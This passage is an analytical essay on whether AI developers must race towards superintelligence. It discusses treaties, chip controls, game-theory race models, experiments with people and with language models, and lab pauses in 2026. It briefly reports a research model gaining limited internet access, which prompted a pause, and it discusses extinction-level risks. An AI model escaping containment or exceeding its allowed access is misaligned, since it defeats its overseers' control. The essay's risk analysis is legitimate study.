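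This mechanism can support such a strong claim only if it is as reliable as Yudkowsky and Soares say. Kraus doubts that it is, because developers can pause training, test a model and change it, and could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on systems too weak to kill everyone may not reveal how a stronger one would behave. Kraus thinks they haven't shown that weaker and stronger systems will behave so differently.

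In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts a significant chance of extinction but not near-certainty, partly because people might design a superintelligence to be humble and cautious. Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has also put the claim less strongly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed international agreement calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. This version allows for exceptions and is much easier to defend.

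The remedy still requires almost everyone to refrain from building superintelligence. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the creation of a superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", which means a single exception could defeat the treaty they propose. They contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people generally credit with limiting the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

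Voluntary restraint would be a poor way to meet that standard. If 190 states each had an independent 1% chance of building a superintelligence, the chance that at least one did so would be 85%. The draft treaty is therefore meant to limit who *can* build one. It would require monitoring any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and deny such hardware to states that don't join. Members would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent development in those states. If these controls left only five states able to build a superintelligence, each with the same 1% chance, the overall risk would be about 5%.

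Such a treaty has to avoid the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as the risk that one mistaken refusal blocks a project that needs everyone's agreement. If each of 190 states had an independent 5% chance of refusing to ratify, the chance of all ratifying would be about 0.006%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, 2025) instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which could begin without unanimous support.

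Controlling chips is more reliable than persuasion because it works even on governments that don't share the treaty's aims. Its weakness is that somebody might learn to build a superintelligence with far fewer chips. According to the treaty's annotations, enforcement might become substantially harder if a new method needed less specialized hardware, and the draft treaty allows its limits to change over time.

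How much an imperfect treaty would achieve depends on whether every superintelligence would kill everyone or each only might. Suppose each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, and none prevents the others from being built. With five of them, the chance of extinction is 67%, so a treaty that prevents all but one reduces it to 20%. If every one is lethal, reducing the number from five to one would at most delay extinction. That delay could still save us if people used it to find a safer method, because Yudkowsky and Soares's claim covers only superintelligence built with something like today's techniques and understanding.

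## Why competitors might all race, and what would stop them

Critics of such treaties often reply that competitors would lose too much by slowing down. That reply tends to combine two arguments that depend on very different assumptions.

One is "If we stop, someone else will continue." Its premises are:

1. At least one other competitor is able to build the technology.
2. That competitor will carry on if we stop.
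3. What it builds will arrive about as soon as ours would have, and will be at least as dangerous.

If all three are true, stopping alone achieves little. The argument requires only one other able competitor, so it still holds even if eight of our nine rivals stop.

The other is "Everyone will cut safety, so restraint is impossible." Its premises are:

1. Cutting safety gives a competitor an advantage.
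2. For nearly every competitor, that advantage is worth the extra risk, whatever the others do.
3. No law, agreement or other outside pressure will change this.

This is a near-universal claim, and one careful laboratory refutes it as stated.

The first argument doesn't support the second. It explains why a laboratory might keep going, but not why it would cut safety or why all the capable competitors couldn't stop together. If two laboratories each continue only because the other would, an agreement between them could stop both.

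### How a lead pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition could push teams into cutting safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

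A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the teams' *enmity*. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The result depends on what the teams know about capabilities. With enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

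| Teams | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Danger falls as µ rises because capability then matters more than taking risks. Abandoning every precaution adds only one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, that point can lift the weakest team past the strongest. If they range from 0 to 4, two teams differ by 1.3 points on average, so abandoning precautions often can't change which team wins. When µ is close to zero, capability hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

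Knowledge makes things worse in these examples because teams can tell when taking a risk might help them win. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win only by choosing a safety level below 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of less than 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.3, so it has no reason to compete harder. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, the second team would be tempted to overtake it. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more could choose the maximum safety level without creating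 that temptation.

In this version, only the gap between the top two teams matters. One close rival is enough to make the leader cut safety, while a large lead completely removes the pressure to do so. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's level of safety for a given lead, up to the maximum. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

But a lead doesn't always restrain the team behind. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give two states a simpler choice between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything, racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by about 4.5, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. By their formulas, two equal states then have two stable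 outcomes, one where both pause and one where both race.

If one state instead has a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, it pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. In this case, it is true that "if we stop, someone else will continue", even though not everyone races. If a catastrophe were four times as bad as a safe win is good, the laggard would pause too.

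### When everyone racing depends on one laboratory

Even if every competitor is racing, most of them may not want to. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how this can happen. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must do something before that person will join in. The model is meant for choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others make them, such as joining a riot, going on strike or leaving a boring lecture.

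Five laboratories could all end up racing even if only one would start on its own. If the second will join once one laboratory is racing, the third once two are, the fourth once three are, and the fifth once four are, then the first laboratory's start will bring in the others one by one.

If we change the second laboratory's threshold from 1 to 2, the first still races, but no other laboratory will join when only one is racing. The number racing falls from five to one, although only one laboratory has changed, becoming slightly more cautious. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99. The same small change turns a riot of 100 people into one person breaking a window. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

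Universal racing is poor evidence about what each competitor would do if the others held back. If we drew each of the five thresholds at random from 0 to 4, all five laboratories would race 41% of the time, none would race 33% of the time, and only some would race the remaining 26% of the time.

Which laboratory stops also matters. Granovetter's basic model doesn't cover leaving, but suppose laboratories stop when fewer others are racing than their threshold. In the original group, if a regulator stops the laboratory with a threshold of 0, the one with a threshold of 4 sees only three others racing and stops too. The rest then drop out one after another. If the regulator stops the laboratory with a threshold of 4, the other four carry on.

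Preventing a race can be easier than stopping one. In the group with the changed threshold, if no laboratory is racing at first, only one starts. But if all five are already racing, each sees four others racing, so none has a reason to stop.

### Whether racing is best whatever the others do

People who think racing is inevitable often call it a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing this way before arguing against it. In Granovetter's terms, every competitor in a prisoner's dilemma has a threshold of zero, so stopping one has no effect on the others.

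The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two people who see no way to stop the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that falling months behind could mean staying behind permanently, so any treaty would be unstable. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AI, because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. Ash thinks deterrence would work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

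*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers with a short calculation. Suppose winning has value W, losing control of the AI has value −D, and nobody building it has value 0. If the winner loses control with probability q, building while the other side pauses has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is above W/(W + D). Ash's 50% threshold is therefore right only if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

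Above that threshold the game is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the contest for superintelligence a "trust dilemma". They argue that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first, and that these same assumptions imply a race would be extremely dangerous.

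One commenter on the essay objected that doom may not be so much worse than winning. A leader might think superintelligence would let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age, or might hope to shape the whole future. If W is that large, the threshold moves back towards 50%.

A bigger difficulty is that W, D and q can differ between competitors. Restraint is stable only if every competitor able to race thinks the risk is above its own threshold, so the hopeful conclusion also depends on a claim about nearly all competitors. If ten competitors each have an independent 10% chance of thinking the risk is low enough to race, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. This resembles the unilateralist's curse. The essay shows that racing isn't always rational, but an agreement among many competitors would still need a way to deal with those who disagree about the risk.

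### When some competitors have more influence

Differences in influence can help or hurt, depending on how competitors affect one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) simulated developers that either always follow safety precautions or never do. The unsafe ones develop faster and spend nothing on safety, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Each developer competes with its neighbours in a network and sometimes copies one of them, with copying more likely when that neighbour's total payoff is higher.

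If everyone has the same number of links and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behaviour tends to spread at some levels of risk even though safety is better for the group. In a short race for a large prize, this happens when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then tried networks of 1,000 developers in which a few hubs had many links and most developers had few. Unsafe development became much less common across much of that range, because the hubs leaned towards safety and others copied them. Making the most connected hubs permanently safe reduced unsafe development further. In long races, where profits along the way mattered more than the final prize, one permanently safe developer in the largest hub usually converted everyone else to safe development. In low-risk races, however, this also suppressed innovation that would have benefited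 the group.

The result depends on hubs earning more by competing in more races. When the researchers divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, most of the effect disappeared. So the model is better evidence about unequal rewards than about networks in general.

The model is also very different from a contest between a few AI companies. A company can study its rivals and plan ahead, while the simulated developers only imitate and have no strategies such as "be safe if my rival is safe." More importantly, a disaster in the model hurts only those who took the risk. If one unsafe system could harm everyone, reducing unsafe developers from 60% to 10% of the population would still leave a hundred of them.

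### When two identical rivals share the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a disaster that hurts everyone equally and reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two identical players can each deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Deployment costs I. With probability π, the system is safe and the first player to deploy wins a prize worth V. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D.

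If the winner takes everything, the leader can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, while the follower can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. Each player prefers to lead when V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each player 1,000. Both players will rush to deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, although the leader can expect a net gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 262.5. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region". If the catastrophe cost 10,000 instead, the upper threshold would rise to about 2,500 but the lower one would stay at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe would widen the gap without deterring either player.

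The cancellation is exact only if the players are equally safe. If they aren't, the advantage of going first changes by D times the difference between a player's own chance of safety and its rival's. Suppose the prize is 100 and both players agree that one has an 80% chance of building a safe system and the other 70%. With D at 1,000, the less safe player would do 40 worse by going first than by following, so it would rather let the safer one lead. A larger catastrophe would deter it even more.

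Tan also considers a case in which each player believes it is the safer one. Both then have an extra reason to hurry, and that reason gets stronger as D increases. So differences in safety help if the players agree about them, but disagreement about who is safer makes the race worse.

Tan's result depends even more on a second assumption, that a player that doesn't deploy becomes the follower to a rival that does. If holding back could lead to nobody deploying, the alternative would be worth zero, and the harm from a catastrophe would count in full. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. But then "someone else will continue" is a premise of the model, so the model can't also be evidence for it.

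Identical players don't have to race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also model two identical firms that would both lose everything in a disaster, but let each firm change speed at any time and respond to the other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of it. From an even start level with safety, there are three possibilities:

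- If the risk is low, both firms race.
- If it is moderate, both racing and both keeping pace with safety are equilibria.
- If it is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

In one of the paper's moderate-risk examples, a leader whose rival always races earns only about 1.5% more by racing than by slowing down until the rival catches up. Both firms would do better, though, if both kept pace with safety. Even when the risk is higher, the leader keeps racing if safety has already fallen far enough behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

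The two models also suggest different remedies. Tan proposes either making a player that deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit, or sharing the prize with the loser. With the figures above, the players would wait as long as their joint interest requires only if the loser received about 49% of the prize. Fudenberg and Koh emphasise prompt disclosure, because a firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At moderate risk, keeping pace with safety can be stable only if rivals react soon enough.

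Fudenberg and Koh's result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge increases danger, because the two models give competitors different choices. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating, and each is more willing to hold back if it will soon find out that the other hasn't.

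### Whether AI development is a race at all

All of these models assume that getting ahead is valuable. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward it. Grace compares AI developers to cities each trying to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do. A city can't tell from watching the others whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

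The distinction matters because people cite the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at agreement. Both arguments require the incentives to be those of a race, and everyone hurrying doesn't prove that they are. In an earlier article for Time, Grace described a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person sprinting may break the ice for everyone.

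Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, divides the case for the United States racing to build AI into four claims: AI could give one superpower a decisive advantage, it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, the country could get it soon enough to justify the effort, and trying would still be its best option after rivals reacted. Someone can accept the first three and reject the last. AI could also cause a catastrophe without being controllable enough to give any country lasting dominance.

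The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article in the online magazine Lawfare. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line, so a country could win permanently only by using its lead to disable its rivals. Leads also tend to be short because knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Customers can also switch between AI products fairly easily, so being first may not bring lasting market dominance.

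The best reply is that AI might improve itself. Aschenbrenner worries that if each system helps build a better one, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up. Arbel and Tokson consider this a possible route to a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. They also note that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, though they think AI knowledge spreads more easily. Nobody can settle this from the history of ordinary software, because self-improving AI might behave differently.

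Competitors can have reason to race even without a finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has none, profits depend on who is ahead at each moment, and firms still race when the risk is low. A temporary lead can be worth cutting safety for if it brings in enough money or military power while it lasts.

When knowledge leaks from the leader to its rivals, it can both help and hinder restraint. Rivals that depend on copying the leader will slow down when it does, which undermines the premise that someone else would reach the same point about as soon. But leaks also create more competitors who could continue, and an agreement would have to include them.

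Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can start one, because each country treats the other's investment as a threat and responds with its own. In Granovetter's model, a single false rumour might be enough. In the group with the changed threshold, one laboratory races and the other four hold back. If the second laboratory hears a false rumour that the third has started racing, it counts two racers and joins in. The third then sees two real racers and starts, which makes the rumour true, and the fourth and fifth follow.

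## Whether competitors do all race

Race models depend on assumptions about how competitors respond to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond when a little real money is at stake.

### People in a simulated race

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

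The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Even under the 90% maximum, a little unsafe play could greatly raise a player's expected score. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chose unsafe just once, that player would win outright and face only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points. If both always chose unsafe, each could expect only about 7 points.

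Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play unsafe less often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. Both predictions failed. After the first round, players chose unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that the researchers added later. Their choice of gamble barely predicted how they played.

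The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes than patterns the researchers predicted, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. For someone who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The link was weaker in the type of statistical model the researchers had planned to use, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. But that model gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, which may hide some of the influence the players had on each other.

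The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. In simpler versions, players who were further behind were less likely to switch, but not significantly so. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of the habits that led to it.

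At every level of risk, some players almost never played unsafe and others almost always did. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, sorted 341 of the participants by how they played. About 50% opened aggressively and tended to copy their rival, and 39% opened cautiously. The rest were evenly divided between players who took risks to catch up and players who mostly repeated their own moves. The groups overlap, so these percentages are rough.

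Players behaved much less uniformly than incentives alone would have suggested. Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled which strategies would spread if players copied whoever earned more. With the model's main settings, players choose unsafe about 99% of the time under the 10% maximum, 98% under the 60% maximum and 2% under the 90% maximum. The real players chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The settings that best fitted the data included so much random variation that success hardly affected which strategies spread.

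### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race. The table gives the average share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds, and how many of each model's games resembled those of the human groups.

| Player | Unsafe moves | Cautious openers | Aggressive openers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
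| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% |

GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but judging from the moves, it did so for different reasons. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its 33% average does not reflect consistently mild risk-taking.

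Most of the models were also much more uniform than people. If competing firms let copies of one model make decisions like these, the firms might behave more alike than they would under human managers. Whether they all raced would then depend heavily on which model they used and what they told it. When Pham and colleagues changed a description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way.

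Only two models played in races with more than two players. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54% of the time in two-player races, but the payoffs and instructions were also different there, so the extra rivals may not explain the increase.

A model can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested for this in an eighth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected Qwen's choices if P meant safe but not if Q did. The seven models in the table didn't take these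 comprehension tests, so some of their apparent policies may be reactions to wording.

Neither study can establish how many real firms would race. Nobody in the game can stop, because even safe development moves a company forward. A setback hurts only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could also hurt rivals and the public. The players answer to no regulators, investors or employees, and they can't negotiate. Still, the human results make it harder to assume that competitors facing the same incentives will all make the same choice.

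### Two pauses in 2026

Real laboratories can stop, and two leading ones did so temporarily in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the first big stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The two main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, according to the announcement as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company could extend it if safety and security hadn't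 improved enough by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

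These pauses refute the claim that no serious competitor will ever slow down. Anthropic's is the stronger counterexample because the company gave up time without an accident forcing it to. OpenAI's pause is easier to reconcile with a race, since a company that has just discovered a hole in its containment has its own reasons to fix it before continuing.

But a company can pause and still be racing, if racing means developing AI faster than it thinks safe because of its competitors. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that the industry has to slow down and that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He also rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Someone who holds both views may well delay one model and still go faster than they would without rivals. Both pauses are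 therefore consistent with the claim that nearly every competitor races most of the time.

### Why six weeks may buy only a few days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points out that the company's researchers can keep improving their methods during those weeks with the models they already have. A run that starts in January can then use better methods than one that started in November, so it recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

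A shorter wait can have a larger effect if it is repeated. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effect grows because each model helps build the next, so every round of improvement starts a little later.

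Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that this would postpone the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one on hold. Their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's because they used the AI Futures Project's own model. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, all these estimates will be wrong.

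Competition can shrink the benefit further, even if a laboratory stops all its research. Suppose three laboratories would reach a dangerous capability after 100, 102 and 110 weeks. If only the first stops for six weeks, the second reaches the capability first, and it arrives only two weeks later than it would have. If the first two both stop for six weeks, the delay is the full six weeks. However long those two stop, the delay can't exceed ten weeks unless the third stops too.

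None of these figures measures what Anthropic does with the time. Better protection for its model weights could prevent a theft that would give a competitor months of progress, but that benefit wouldn't be counted as a delay in Anthropic's own research.

People also disagree about how much time would be enough. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and reply that the proposed waiting periods wouldn't provide that much time. Lifland thinks the world needs many years, and that American restraint alone probably can't provide them because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development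 as slowly as it could without losing.

### Whether one pause can lead to others

Anthropic's delay would matter far more if it led rivals to slow down too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes OpenAI as wanting to pace development. But a company gives up much less by supporting common rules than by delaying a model, and it can sincerely want rules while still racing until they take effect.

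*DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives.

The letter is good evidence that many insiders would prefer everyone to slow down together. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that, and each would still race if the others stopped. We would have to see a laboratory give something up in response to its rivals' restraint to tell whether it would hold back when they did.

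In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a way to find out whether competitors would all keep racing. One leading laboratory would stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and invite others to join the pause. It would define the pause itself, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. If nobody joined, it would start training again, having lost some of its lead but not its place in the industry.

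Irving acknowledges that the laboratory would have to judge whether its pause was influencing anyone, and companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. A rival might slow down because it is short of chips, or announce a pause while continuing in private. After every round of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players saw exactly what their rival had done, which made it easy to answer a safe move with another. Laboratories would need something similar, such as outside inspectors who could confirm that a training run had stopped.

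### Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons

Fears that a dangerous technology will spread to almost everyone able to build it are older than AI. At a press conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There were four at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France.

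By 1975 at most seven states had nuclear weapons: those four, China, India (which had tested one device) and Israel (which has never confirmed having any). Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number to nine. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them, so ten states are known or believed to have built nuclear weapons in about eighty years.

Twenty-five states would have been a small minority of the world's countries. Kennedy's warning is close to a near-universal claim only if we count just the states that could build a bomb or soon would be able to. West Germany, Japan, Canada, Italy and Sweden all had the industry to build one, and none of them did. Kennedy also added "unless we are successful", meaning in limiting the spread. Governments then put a great deal of work into limiting it, so the low number today doesn't prove that the fear was unreasonable.

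One explanation for the low number is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, so each can hold back with less fear that a neighbour is secretly building a bomb. But states that had no interest in the bomb could sign without giving anything up, so the treaty doesn't explain all of its members' restraint. It also didn't prevent Iraq, Libya and North Korea from running secret programmes while they were members.

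Nuclear weapons are also expensive and difficult to build. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes years to make in large, specialized plants, and exporting countries restrict sales of the equipment. These obstacles discourage governments that are only mildly interested, though they didn't stop Pakistan or North Korea, which were poor but very determined.

Alliances reduced the motive to build nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear programmes. Protection wasn't always enough, since Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies. Some governments also decided that a bomb would make them less safe. Sweden worked on one for years before giving up in the 1960s.

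Each of these restraints failed in some cases, but different restraints worked on different states, and together they kept the exceptions to about 5% of the world's countries. That was far better than Kennedy feared, but the same record would be disastrous for a technology that a single state could use to destroy everyone.

### How far the nuclear case applies to AI

Inspectors can look for chips and data centres much as they look for enrichment plants, because training a frontier model takes a lot of specialized hardware. A trained model is much harder to contain. Every additional bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them with little effort. A treaty on AI would therefore have to guard against the theft of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

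Frontier AI is so expensive that there are few serious competitors, which should make an agreement easier to negotiate. But the expense does little to restrain competitors who have already paid it. Most states never built a nuclear bomb, which is fairly weak evidence that AI companies will hold back voluntarily, because a state saves money by giving up nuclear weapons, whereas a company that gives up frontier AI loses customers and investors.

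Alliances could work better at keeping the countries behind the leaders out of the race. If the United States or China gave its allies reliable access to powerful AI, those allies would have less reason to build their own, just as American protection gave Japan less reason to build nuclear weapons. No ally can offer the United States or China the same bargain.

That is a serious limit, because the leading nuclear powers did race. The United States and the Soviet Union built up most of a world stockpile that reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. More than 150 other countries went without nuclear weapons, but their restraint did not prevent this, since each superpower was watching only the other. The stockpile has since shrunk by more than 80%, partly through agreements between the two. They had time to negotiate because decades passed without a nuclear war. Competing AI developers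 might not have that time if the first superintelligence any of them builds could cause a catastrophe.
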